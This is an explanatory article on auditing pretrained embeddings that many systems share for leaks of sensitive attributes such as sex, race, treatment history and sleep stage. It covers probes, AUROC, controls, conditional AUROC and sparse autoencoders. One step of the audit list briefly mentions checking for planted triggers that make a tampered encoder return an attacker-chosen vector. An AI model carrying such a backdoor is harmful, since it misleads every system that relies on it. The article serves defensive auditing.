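# Auditing a pretrained representation that many systems share

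## What a shared representation is and what it means to encode something

A shared representation is a set of vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) that one pretrained model computes and many separate systems take as input. The model is called an encoder, and the vector it produces for one input is called an embedding. The input may be a photograph, a sentence, a recording or one person's history of clicks and purchases. Anything the vectors reveal about a person is available to all the systems that use them, including those that don't need it. The purpose of an audit is to find out what the vectors reveal and whether it matters.

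An encoder is a function f that turns an input X into an embedding E = f(X). A training program runs many examples through f and adjusts f's internal numbers, called weights, until f does well at some task, such as predicting which video a person will watch next. Inputs that are alike in ways that matter for that task tend to get similar embeddings. Nobody chooses what each number in an embedding represents, and often a number doesn't correspond to any concept that has a name.

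The provider is the team or organisation that trains the encoder, and a consumer is one that builds its own system on the embeddings. The model a consumer trains on top of the embeddings is a downstream head. For example, to train a head for collapsed lungs, a hospital gathers X-rays that a radiologist has labelled, obtains the embedding of each, and fits a model g so that g(E) comes close to the label. Engineers call the encoder frozen when its weights stay fixed like this. Heads range from a single weighted sum to large ranking models in which the embedding is one input among thousands.

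### Why organisations train the encoder once

Systems share a representation largely to avoid repeating work. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that supplies user embeddings to Meta's rankers, the models that order what people see on a product surface such as a feed. A large upstream model can model each user, so that each ranker receives only a compact vector. The upstream model can also learn from activity on several surfaces, and from training labels that a single ranker's team could not easily add. The teams also do not each have to design the same input features.

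Mosaic is a set of encoders. Some store individual preferences in very large tables, some combine counts of likes and comments, some process the sequence of a user's actions, and some are trained jointly with a copy of one target ranker. Each encoder is trained as part of a larger network, and Meta deploys only the part that processes user data. Zheng and colleagues count 37 added embeddings for one surface. The gains are small in percentage terms (0.10% to 0.28% on the headline metrics of three surfaces, in live tests), but they did not require larger rankers.

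YouTube does something similar with a single model. *TOKENMINDS* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model takes a user's recent watches and searches and returns an embedding of 1,152 numbers and forty short codes that each stand for a predicted interest. Rankers for the homepage, the watch page and the short-video page use both as input, as do the retrieval models that pick candidate videos before ranking. YouTube computes the vectors in advance and stores them. The system had run on all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months when the paper came out. *PALATE* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash condenses the stores a consumer has clicked on or ordered from into 256 numbers, which feed the advertising rankers on both the browsing and search pages.

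Hospitals and medical researchers also share embeddings. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, released vectors of 4,096 numbers for a Boston hospital's collection of more than 370,000 chest X-rays, so that researchers could train classifiers with less data and without specialised hardware. According to Google's *CXR Foundation Model* page, an embedding generated once for each X-ray can serve many classifiers. Sharing a model can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, which concerns health records, 128 labelled examples were enough to match local models trained on all the available data, though only after the researchers had trained the shared model further on local records.

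Privacy is the other argument for sharing medical embeddings. A hospital can run the encoder on its own premises and send out only vectors, which *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* describes as reducing privacy risk. The image stays at the hospital, but a small program may still easily read information from a vector that no clinician can read. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, cite several earlier studies in which medical embeddings revealed attributes unrelated to the purpose of the sharing.

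### Four meanings of "encode"

An auditor who reports that an embedding E encodes the hospital an X-ray came from could mean any of four things. The first is that information about the hospital is present in E, meaning that X-rays from different hospitals have differently distributed embeddings. The second is that a simple reader, a small model whose only input is E, can extract the hospital. The third is that a particular downstream head uses the information, so that its output would change if the information did. The fourth is that this use harms someone. People move from one of these claims to the next without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

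An invented example shows how they differ. An encoder turns each chest X-ray into two numbers, E = (e₁, e₂). The X-rays come in equal numbers from two hospitals, North and South, and half of each hospital's images show a collapsed lung. The encoder maps every image to one of four points. Two consumers have each trained a head to detect collapsed lungs. Head A computes e₁, and Head B computes e₁ + 0.5 × e₁ × e₂.

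| Embedding (e₁, e₂) | Lung | Hospital | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | collapsed | North | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | collapsed | South | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | normal | North | −1 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | normal | South | −1 | −1.5 |

The hospital can be determined from E, because the two numbers have the same sign for North and opposite signs for South. But a linear reader, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant, cannot separate the hospitals across the whole collection. For any choice of weights, one North point scores as far above the constant as the other scores below it, and the same is true for South. A reader that can multiply the two numbers separates the hospitals perfectly. An auditor who tried only weighted sums would have reported that the embedding contains nothing about the hospital.

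Head A gives the same score to a North and a South patient whose lungs are in the same state, while head B scores the North patient one point higher. Both heads use the same embeddings, so it is impossible to tell which head a consumer has built by measuring the embeddings alone.

Whether head B does damage depends on the alarm threshold. If the clinic sounds an alarm for every score above 0, head B makes no mistakes. If the clinic raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, head B misses every collapsed lung at South but none at North.

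Each of these gaps occurs in real systems. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), readers that classify an image by its nearest neighbours predicted patients' race little better than chance for almost all the encoders, and a linear reader failed on some of them, but a small neural network still recovered race. The paper adds that this is not enough to conclude that any downstream task uses race as a shortcut.

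A variable can be readable from a system's internal state and play no part in what the system does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between extraction and use in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, with examples from neuroscience and artificial networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that such a variable may be left over from earlier processing. In an experiment cited by *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from a model's representations and measured how its behaviour changed. How well a property could be recovered did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

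The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' internal vectors with others could change the answer, although readers recovered little about the count from those vectors. In the final layer, readers recovered the count very well, but replacing the vectors no longer affected the answer. These layers belong to one network, unlike a finished embedding passed to someone else's model head. Still, the result is a good reason not to clear a downstream system merely because a reader found nothing.

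Harms also need to be considered separately, because a change to the embeddings can reduce one and leave another almost unchanged. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) trained sets of 200 heads on frozen chest X-ray embeddings, then removed the sex, race and age information that a linear reader could find and trained the heads again. With BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text, the heads had wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often among under-40s than in the largest age group, and the removal reduced this gap from 0.167 to 0.054. An attacker's ability to tell whether a patient's record was in a head's training data barely changed (0.698 before, 0.700 after, where 0.5 is chance). The fairness figures come from three repetitions, and the pattern of gaps differed on a second dataset, so the sizes deserve some caution.

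When embeddings leave the organisation, extracting sensitive information from them may be enough to cause harm, even if nobody builds a careless head. In an example from He and colleagues, a hospital releases embeddings for detecting collapsed lungs, and a recipient trains a model on them to find out which patients have had a chest tube, which is part of their treatment history.

### Readers, test data and AUROC

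A probe is a reader that an auditor trains to find out whether an attribute, such as sex or hospital of origin, can be read from E. The encoder has to stay frozen while the probe trains because otherwise, as Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Substance or Style*, nobody could tell whether the information was in the embedding before the test or was added during it.

Linear probes are the usual starting point. The common nonlinear alternative is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which computes many weighted sums, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and combines the results. It can pick up patterns like the sign rule in the invented example. Askari and Golnari's results for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, show how much the choice of probe matters. Before the removal, both kinds of probe predicted patients' sex almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale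 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Afterwards, the linear probe scored 0.683 and the MLP 0.994. Success on new cases proves that the information is present, but the information may still be there when a particular probe fails.

A reader must be tested on new cases because a flexible one can memorise the examples it trains on. Auditors therefore use training data to set the reader's weights, validation data to choose between versions of the reader, and test data only for the final measurement. Askari and Golnari split 15,000 patients into groups of 10,500, 1,500 and 3,000 for their heads. They split by patient rather than by image, which matters because one dataset has about three images per patient, and a reader can score well by recognising a person who appears in both the training and test data. Time is often the natural way to split user histories, and Zhao and colleagues test on a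 later period than the one they train on.

The score on that 0.5-to-1 scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the reader gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative case, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a probe scores five X-rays by how likely each is to come from North. The two North images get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three South images get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Pairing each North image with each South image gives six pairs. The North image with 0.9 scores higher than all three South images, which gives 3 points. The North image with 0.4 scores lower than the one with 0.7, ties with the one with 0.4 and scores higher than the one with 0.3, which gives 1.5 points. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

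AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same wherever anyone sets a threshold. An auditor can also use it to compare rare attributes with common ones, because a score unrelated to the attribute has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however few positives there are. It does not measure how a threshold affects actual decisions, which is where the harm came from in the invented example.

### What a good task score leaves open

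Heads A and B both reach an AUROC of 1.0 for collapsed lungs, because each scores every collapsed lung above every normal one. You can't tell from the AUROC that head B favours one hospital, or that the embedding encodes the hospital at all. Good performance on a task shows that E contains enough information for that task, but doesn't limit what else E might contain.

Rashtchian and colleagues tested this by applying thirty alterations, such as blur, noise and changes of colour, to ordinary photographs and asking whether a small network could tell from the embedding alone which alteration an image had undergone. All six embeddings they tried contained this information, although it isn't needed to recognise the object in a photograph. The network identified the right alteration (or none) 93% to 98% of the time. One of the encoders, SimCLR, was trained on images that included blurred ones,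 using a procedure that rewards similar vectors for altered copies of a picture, but the network could still detect blur from its embeddings. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a classifier similarly recovered patients' sex from the brain-scan embeddings of five encoders, none of which had been trained to recognise it, with balanced accuracy between 0.68 and 0.95 (chance is 0.5).

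A representation may still encode an attribute that was left out of the encoder's inputs. Zhao and colleagues tried giving their encoder each business's main category, but it made almost no difference to the predictions. They sensibly dropped it, explaining that the embeddings of the businesses "likely already encode it", though they inferred this and did not probe for it. Similarly, if a provider deletes a sensitive field from the inputs to keep it out of the outputs, the outputs may still encode it.

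Providers don't usually look either. Zheng and colleagues judge an embedding by how much it improves the rankers, and Liu and colleagues judge one by watch time and engagement. These measures suit the business, and an embedding scores better on them when it carries extra information that helps. Meta goes further and trains each new encoder to add information that its existing embeddings lack. An embedding with room for only one consumer's task would hardly be worth sharing, so some surplus is part of the design, and an audit should determine what that surplus contains.

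### The order of work in an audit

An auditor can start with what information can be extracted from the embedding, then work outwards to the systems that use it and any harm that results. Starting with harm would mean examining every one of those systems without knowing what to look for. The audit still has to go beyond extraction, which alone doesn't show whether a finding matters to anybody.

1. Record the exact encoder version, the consumers that receive its embeddings, and the attributes that would matter if the embeddings revealed them.
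2. Gather cases with known values of those attributes, and split them by person or by date before training any reader.
3. Train linear and nonlinear probes for each named attribute, and compare the results with what a consumer's own task label would already give away.
4. Search for features that nobody thought to name, and for planted input patterns that make a tampered encoder return a vector of an attacker's choosing.
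5. In each downstream system, change the information and see whether the output changes. Include the gravest attributes even where the probes found nothing.
6. Where the output does change, measure who bears the errors, at the thresholds the consumer really uses.
7. Repeat the important checks on the vectors that the live system serves, which may be older than the ones in the laboratory.
8. Remove or restrict what needs it, then go back to the probes, with at least one nonlinear reader among them.

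## Testing for a named attribute

Probing an embedding for a named attribute takes little computation. In a study by He and colleagues, all 45 runs on hospital X-rays took about 22 minutes in total, excluding data loading. Most of the effort goes into choosing what to test, finding labels and ruling out other explanations for a high score.

### Setting up the test

The auditor first lists the systems that use the embeddings and what each one uses them for, because the same probe score can mean different things for different tasks. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the output of a system that detects collapsed lungs already helps predict who has had a chest tube, much more than the output of a system that detects broken ribs.

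The list should also record which vector each consumer receives. A text encoder processes its input in layers, and engineers can take the embedding from any of them, either by averaging the vectors of all the words or by using the vector of one summary token. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared these choices across 25 text models. An early layer gave the best results in 61% of runs that used averaging, and a late layer did in 67% of runs that used the summary token. The study measured performance on ordinary tasks, but a probe for a sensitive attribute could also miss something if it reads a different layer from the one consumers receive.

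A test result may not hold if the encoder is retrained. In *MultiContrievers* (2024), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues trained 25 search encoders from different random starting weights and measured how easily probes could extract gender and occupation. The results depended heavily on the starting weights and the order of the training data.

The next step is to choose the attributes before looking at any scores. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty tests for attributes that the embedding doesn't encode will produce one false alarm on average, and an auditor who picks the highest score afterwards will report it. For their hospital study, He and colleagues chose one task and one attribute. The consumer's task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. They fixed this pair before the main analysis, although their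 earlier exploratory runs had used the same images.

The attribute labels must be reliable, because random labelling errors lower a probe's score and may lead the auditor to clear an embedding that leaks the attribute. They must also cover the same cases as the task labels. He and colleagues decided against using three large public X-ray collections because their labels came from written radiology reports and developers had already trained medical encoders on the images. They instead used CANDID-PTX, which came from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, and in which experts had outlined each tube on the image.

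Splitting the data by person can greatly change the result. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, trained readers on embeddings of EEGs, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. With the BIOT encoder, one reader scored 0.753 above its controls on a correlation scale when the same people appeared in the training and test data. When the test people were new, the margin fell to 0.399. The higher figure is relevant when a consumer already holds labelled recordings of the people it wants to know about, and the lower one when it does not.

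Differences between hospitals or other sites can cause a similar problem. If one hospital inserts more chest tubes than another, a probe can identify the hospital's scanner and base its prediction on that hospital's rate. Testing the probe on hospitals left out of its training data shows whether it works without this information. CANDID-PTX comes from a single hospital, so it can't support this check.

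The auditor then trains the probes. The probes He and colleagues used were logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, and an MLP with two hidden layers. They trained each MLP three times from different random starts, averaged its predictions, and kept whichever type of probe did better on validation data. Linear probes alone can recover a lot of information about patients, and not only from RAD-DINO. To predict patients' sex on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays, Askari and Golnari measured AUROCs of 0.89 with BiomedCLIP and 0.98 with DINOv2, an encoder for general images. For race, the AUROCs were 0.68 with BiomedCLIP, 0.76 with DINOv2 and 0.78 with RAD-DINO.

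Each score needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which redraws the test patients at random, with repeats, and recalculates the AUROC each time. He and colleagues did this 1,000 times and reported the range of the middle 95% of results. They redrew patients rather than images because several images of one patient are not independent. Their intervals don't include variation from retraining the probe.

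Even a precise score doesn't measure each patient's risk. Askari and Golnari checked whether their privacy attack posed a greater risk to patients whose demographics an encoder represented more strongly. On CheXpert, all 72 correlations they calculated were between -0.035 and 0.035.

### What the controls rule out

A high probe score can come from a fault in the test or from something simpler than the attribute. Controls repeat the test with one part changed to check whether the score stays high.

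**Shuffled labels.** The auditor randomly shuffles the training labels among the cases, retrains the probe and tests it on the true labels. Shuffling breaks the link between the embeddings and the labels, so a score well above chance points to a fault, such as test cases in the training data. The auditor must rerun the whole pipeline, including any scaling or compression of the embeddings. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies this control separately within each split of the data.

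Shuffling also shows how far a score can differ from 0.5 by chance. He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels twenty times among patients with the same diagnosis, using embeddings they had already treated to hide the tubes. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting scores was 0.578. One of the groups had so few tube patients that a score of 0.55 would have been little evidence that the embeddings still revealed the tubes.

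Shuffling labels across the whole dataset removes differences between groups, which can make the control too easy to beat. Suppose 30% of patients at one hospital have a tube and 5% at another. A probe that only recognises the hospital will easily beat the shuffled control. Shuffling within each hospital keeps the local rates, so a probe has to pick up something about individual patients to do better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, where a probe could predict success from how far into a text the model had got. Shuffling labels only among states at the same position controlled for this, and the real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

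The auditor can compare the trained encoder with a random encoder, which has the same architecture but random weights. A random encoder's output can still retain a good deal of information about the input. If a probe predicts the attribute equally well from both encoders' outputs, the encoder's training did not put the attribute in the representation. Systems that use the representation can still read the attribute, but changing the training data may not remove it.

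To get a chance baseline, Tai replaced the embeddings with random vectors that had no connection to the recordings, and separately attached real embeddings to the wrong recordings. A random encoder doesn't give a chance baseline, and neither does compressing real embeddings with a random matrix. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the compressed vectors still carry part of the original.

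The auditor trains a baseline probe on simple measurements of the raw input, such as an image's brightness. If it predicts the attribute as well as the embedding probe does, simple properties of the input may be enough to reveal the attribute, as when one hospital's scanner produces darker images. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which tests video models, a baseline probe given only brightness, contrast and motion reached an AUROC of 0.576 to 0.659. Even the weakest model beat its own baseline by 0.16. The baseline should be strong, so the EEG protocol compares each encoder with the better of its sets of hand-designed features.

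In a privacy audit, a simple baseline that does well doesn't excuse a leak, because the consumer doesn't have the image and gets the attribute only through the vector. The same result counts against the encoder in research on representations. Comparing the encoder with the baseline helps to locate the source of the leak.

Results below 0.5 also need attention. *Have I Seen Enough?* treats 0.428 as just as informative as 0.572, since anyone can turn one into the other by reversing the order of the scores.

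### The dispute over strong probes

A powerful enough probe might learn the attribute for itself instead of finding it in the embedding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language encoder's vectors. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be an adjective. The encoder could not have learned these assignments, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

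Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than MLPs that had similar accuracy on the real task. In one comparison, a layer of the encoder ELMo and a random representation gave nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but selectivity was much higher for ELMo.

The measure has drawn two main criticisms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor match for the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but only one of them in the control task, where the best strategy is to memorise the list and guess the most common tag for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that success on the control task comes only from the probe. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one sharply reduced control accuracy for all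 three of the paper's probing methods. A good representation makes words easier to tell apart and therefore easier to memorise, so subtracting control accuracy can penalise it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered another approach, which measures the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this until Bob has every label. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. *EigenNoise* (2022) sets out the total, which in simplified notation is

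L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | their embeddings)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and each p comes from a probe trained on all the earlier blocks.

In an invented example, 800 people have a yes-or-no attribute, and their labels are sent in blocks that end at persons 100, 200, 400 and 800. Without useful embeddings, sending the labels takes 800 bits. With embedding P, a probe trained on the first 100 people gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, so each later label takes 0.152 bits and the total is 100 + 700 × 0.152, or about 206 bits. With embedding Q, the probe is no better than chance until it has been trained on 400 people and then does as well as the probe on P, so the total is 400 + 400 × 0.152, or about 461 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but the attribute is much easier to extract from P.

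*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a second way to calculate a code length, by adding a penalty for the probe's complexity to its prediction errors. Voita and Titov report that code lengths gave more stable results than ordinary probe scores.

The dispute matters less for a shared embedding than it did for linguistics. If an embedding is statistically independent of an attribute, no probe, however powerful, can beat chance on new people except by luck. Hewitt and Liang's worry arises because the same words appear in the training and test data. Splitting the data by person prevents the equivalent problem. An auditor can check the split by giving each person one random label for all their records. If a probe predicts those labels better than chance in the test data, it is recognising people and the split has failed.

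An auditor should include a strong probe, since a recipient could train one too. The auditor can also use code length to estimate how many labelled cases the recipient would need.

### Four tests on the same EEG embeddings

An embedding can pass one privacy test and fail another. Tai audited three encoders (BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT) on recordings of twenty people, and further tested LaBraM on three other collections. Tai compared four common tests with a probe for the recording's spectrum, the strength of the brain's rhythms at each frequency.

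| Test | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw copying | Near-duplicate recordings that could explain the other results | No neighbouring pair of recording segments was nearly identical |
| Membership inference | Whether an attacker can tell which recordings trained a head | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Identity linkage | Whether an attacker can match a new embedding to a known person | Correct for 95% of segments with BIOT, 76% with LaBraM and 47% with EEGPT, but 20% for LaBraM on sleep recordings |
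| Differentially private training | Whether adding noise while training a head reduces the leak | Almost no reduction unless the head became much less accurate |

The embeddings look safe to release on the first test alone, and the membership inference results are mostly reassuring too. The identity linkage results suggest that release is unsafe for BIOT but not for the sleep recordings, and this attack applies only when the attacker already has examples from the target person.

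In all eight settings, the spectrum probe beat the stronger of its two control embeddings on people absent from its training data. The mean margin ranged from 0.284 to 0.451, and the lowest bound of any 95% interval was 0.174. Tai's decision rule subtracts the excess found by the other tests from this margin. It blocked release in all eight settings, whereas membership and identity tests alone would have allowed it.

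The evidence for a leak is good, but two of the four comparisons are weaker than they seem. The copying test checks for duplicates among the raw recordings and doesn't involve rebuilding a recording from its embedding, so it can't show that rebuilding is impossible. The differential privacy test uses the same prediction, such as asleep or awake, as both the head's useful task and the attribute that leaks, so no amount of noise could preserve the task and remove the attribute. The decision rule also subtracts an AUROC excess from a correlation, and Tai acknowledges that the two are not in common units.

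The strength of a brain rhythm is not obviously sensitive either, so Tai also trained a linear probe to recover which of five sleep stages a person was in. On five people left out of training, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.509, compared with 0.2 for always naming the most common stage and about 0.21 for the controls. A person's sleep stage is a more meaningful disclosure, though the result comes from repeated splits of only thirteen people.

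Tai also tested whether a decoder built for one encoder works on another. In one pairing, Tai trained a linear decoder to recover the spectrum from BIOT embeddings, then fitted a linear map from LaBraM embeddings to BIOT embeddings using recordings that had been through both encoders. For a new person, the attacker applies the map to the LaBraM embedding and runs the BIOT decoder on the result. This method beat the controls in all six pairings of the three encoders. The average margin ranged from 0.244 to 0.435, and the lowest end of any interval was 0.081.

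A provider therefore can't assume that switching to another encoder will stop a leak. The practical threat from the map is narrower, because an attacker who has the original recordings can calculate the spectrum from them and train a decoder for the new encoder directly. The map is most useful to someone who has pairs of embeddings but no recordings.

### What the task label already reveals

He and colleagues' probe identified chest tubes from RAD-DINO embeddings of CANDID-PTX images with an AUROC of 0.934. Part of that score comes from the diagnosis. Most patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, so someone who knew only the diagnosis could make a good guess about whether a tube was present. He and colleagues call this imputation and work out how well it can perform.

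Let W be the consumer's task label (1 for pneumothorax) and Z the attribute (1 for a tube). Let π₁ be the proportion of cases with a tube that have W = 1, let π₀ be the same proportion among cases without a tube, and let β = π₁ − π₀.

Now use W itself as the score for Z. Pick a random tube case and a random case without a tube. The tube case scores higher if it has a pneumothorax and the other doesn't, which happens with probability π₁(1 − π₀). The two tie if both have one or neither does, with probability π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀), and a tie counts as half. So

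AUROC = π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + β/2

If the attribute is rarer among positive cases, β is negative and the guesser reverses the scores. The best AUROC achievable from W alone is therefore 0.5 + |β|/2, which is the imputation ceiling.

CANDID-PTX contains 19,237 X-rays. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube, and 1,253 show both.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
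|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 1,253 | 170 | 1,423 |
| No chest tube | 1,943 | 15,871 | 17,814 |
| Total | 3,196 | 16,041 | 19,237 |

Here π₁ = 1,253 / 1,423 ≈ 0.88 and π₀ = 1,943 / 17,814 ≈ 0.11, so β ≈ 0.77 and the ceiling is about 0.886. That score can be reached from the diagnoses alone, without an X-ray or an embedding. The diagnosis can therefore account for most of the gap between 0.5 and the probe's 0.934, so the gap alone does not show a large leak.

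### Conditional AUROC

To find out what information the embedding adds to the task label, the auditor compares only cases with the same label. Among patients who all have a pneumothorax, or who all lack one, the diagnosis doesn't predict who has a tube. Any better-than-chance performance by a probe within these groups is conditional leakage.

To compute conditional AUROC, the auditor calculates the AUROC for Z within each of the two groups, then averages the results, weighting each group by how many pairs it has of one case with a tube and one without. A predictor that uses only the task label scores exactly 0.5, however closely the label and the attribute are associated.

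The conditional AUROC for RAD-DINO was 0.870, with a 95% interval of 0.850 to 0.889. This means that, given two X-rays with the same diagnosis, one with a tube and one without, the probe ranked the one with the tube higher about 87% of the time. A linear probe alone reached 0.822. The other two encoders also leaked this information, with MLPs scoring 0.814 on DINOv2 and 0.803 on BiomedCLIP.

The result depends heavily on a small group of patients. Across the whole collection, the pneumothorax group supplies 1,253 × 1,943 pairs (about 2.4 million), and the other group supplies 170 × 15,871 (about 2.7 million). More than half of the weight therefore falls on a group with only 170 tube images, or 34 in each test set. He and colleagues recommend also reporting each group's AUROC, because a good average can hide a group in which the probe does very well.

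Subtracting the ceiling from 0.934 gives 0.048, which understates what the embedding adds. About 80% of the pairs behind the unconditional score have different diagnoses, and the diagnosis alone ranks nearly all of those correctly. This leaves the embedding little room to improve the overall figure, even though it separates patients with the same diagnosis well. The conditional and unconditional scores also come from different attackers, and the one used for the conditional score had the diagnosis as well as the embedding.

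### Scores above and below the ceiling

An AUROC above the ceiling proves that there is conditional leakage, apart from sampling error. To see why, suppose there is none. Cases with the same task label then have the same distribution of embeddings whether or not they have a tube. When a random tube case and a random case without one share a label, any score ranks them correctly half the time. When their labels differ, the score can only exploit the difference in labels. Let A be the probability that the score ranks a W = 1 case above a W = 0 case. Adding up the possibilities gives

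AUROC = ½ + β(A − ½)

Since A lies between 0 and 1, the result can't exceed 0.5 + |β|/2. RAD-DINO's score exceeded this ceiling. The interval for the score starts at 0.922, above the interval for the ceiling, which ends at 0.896.

A score at or below the ceiling doesn't prove anything. Suppose a probe ranks every same-diagnosis pair in CANDID-PTX correctly but gets only three quarters of the other pairs right. Its AUROC is about 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80, which is below the ceiling of 0.886, even though anyone who knows the diagnosis can identify the tube perfectly from the embedding. He and colleagues found a milder version of this problem after they used an erasure method on the embeddings.

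In the extreme case, a probe for Z can score exactly 0.5 even though the embedding helps reveal Z. In an example from He and colleagues, W and Z are independent coin flips and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone contains no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can determine Z exactly. Consumers usually have W for their training cases and try to predict it for the rest, so an auditor should assume that they can combine W with the embedding.

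A conditional AUROC of 0.5 is better evidence of safety, but it isn't proof either, because the probe may have been too weak or trained on too few cases.

### A separate verdict for each consumer

The ceiling depends on the consumer's task, so no single verdict on an embedding holds for every consumer. He and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labeled for forty visible attributes. For high cheekbones, β is 0.684 and the ceiling is 0.842 when the consumer detects smiling, but β is −0.018 and the ceiling is 0.509 when the consumer predicts whether someone is young.

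Suppose a probe for high cheekbones scores 0.80 on an embedding that both consumers receive. The second consumer is certainly learning something that its task label doesn't reveal. The score doesn't show whether the same is true of the first, so the auditor has to calculate the conditional AUROC. High cheekbones aren't private information, but the calculation would be the same for a diagnosis or a religion.

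The ceiling can also differ between two consumers with the same task. A hospital that treats a larger share of its collapsed lungs without a tube than Dunedin does will have a smaller β and a lower ceiling. The auditor therefore needs label counts from the population each consumer serves.

The formula covers only a single yes-or-no label, but many consumers hold more than one. A hospital that knows the diagnosis, the ward and the length of stay can guess whether a tube is present better than one that knows only the diagnosis. The auditor should therefore train a model to predict the attribute from all the consumer's labels together, then measure how much adding the embedding improves the predictions.

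## Finding features nobody has named

A probe can find an attribute only if somebody thought to test for it and had the labels. A record of purchases might also reveal a pregnancy, a house move or a religious diet, and nobody can list every such attribute in advance. An auditor can search without a list by splitting the embeddings into parts and looking at what the people who share each part have in common, or by rebuilding the input from the embedding and checking which details are recovered.

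### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, is that networks can fit more than 256 features into an embedding of 256 numbers by giving each feature a direction (a pattern across all the numbers) rather than a number of its own. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as each input has only a few of the features.

In an invented example, an embedding uses two numbers to represent four kinds of shopper. Dog owners have the direction (1, 0), cat owners (−1, 0), gardeners (0, 1) and video gamers (0, −1). Someone who buys a lot for a dog and a little for a garden gets 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). Someone who buys equally for a dog and a cat gets (0, 0), the same as someone who buys for neither. The four features fit into two numbers only because few people combine opposite ones.

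Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a study from Amazon, argue that user embeddings should have this structure. They suppose that each shopper has a few behavioural modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent", with weights that add up to 1, and that each purchase comes from one of these modes. Suppose also that the encoder gives every product a vector and averages the vectors of a shopper's purchases. A share w₁ of the purchases comes from mode 1, whose products have the average vector d₁, and the same holds for the other modes. The embedding is therefore approximately

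u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

where K is the number of modes. For an encoder that averages, this equation is exact in expectation. Many user encoders are transformers, which process each purchase in the context of the others, and for them the equation is an assumption that needs testing.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that an auditor can train without labels on a collection of embeddings to estimate the directions and each person's weights.

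The SAE has an encoder of its own, separate from the encoder under audit. For each latent, it computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

z = ReLU(Wu + b)

The result zⱼ is the activation of latent j. The SAE's decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

û = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

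The m directions form the dictionary, and m is usually larger than the number of values in the embedding. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make this loss small:

L = ‖u − û‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second penalizes every activation, which pushes most activations to zero, and the auditor sets the strength of this penalty with λ. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making any more activations zero.

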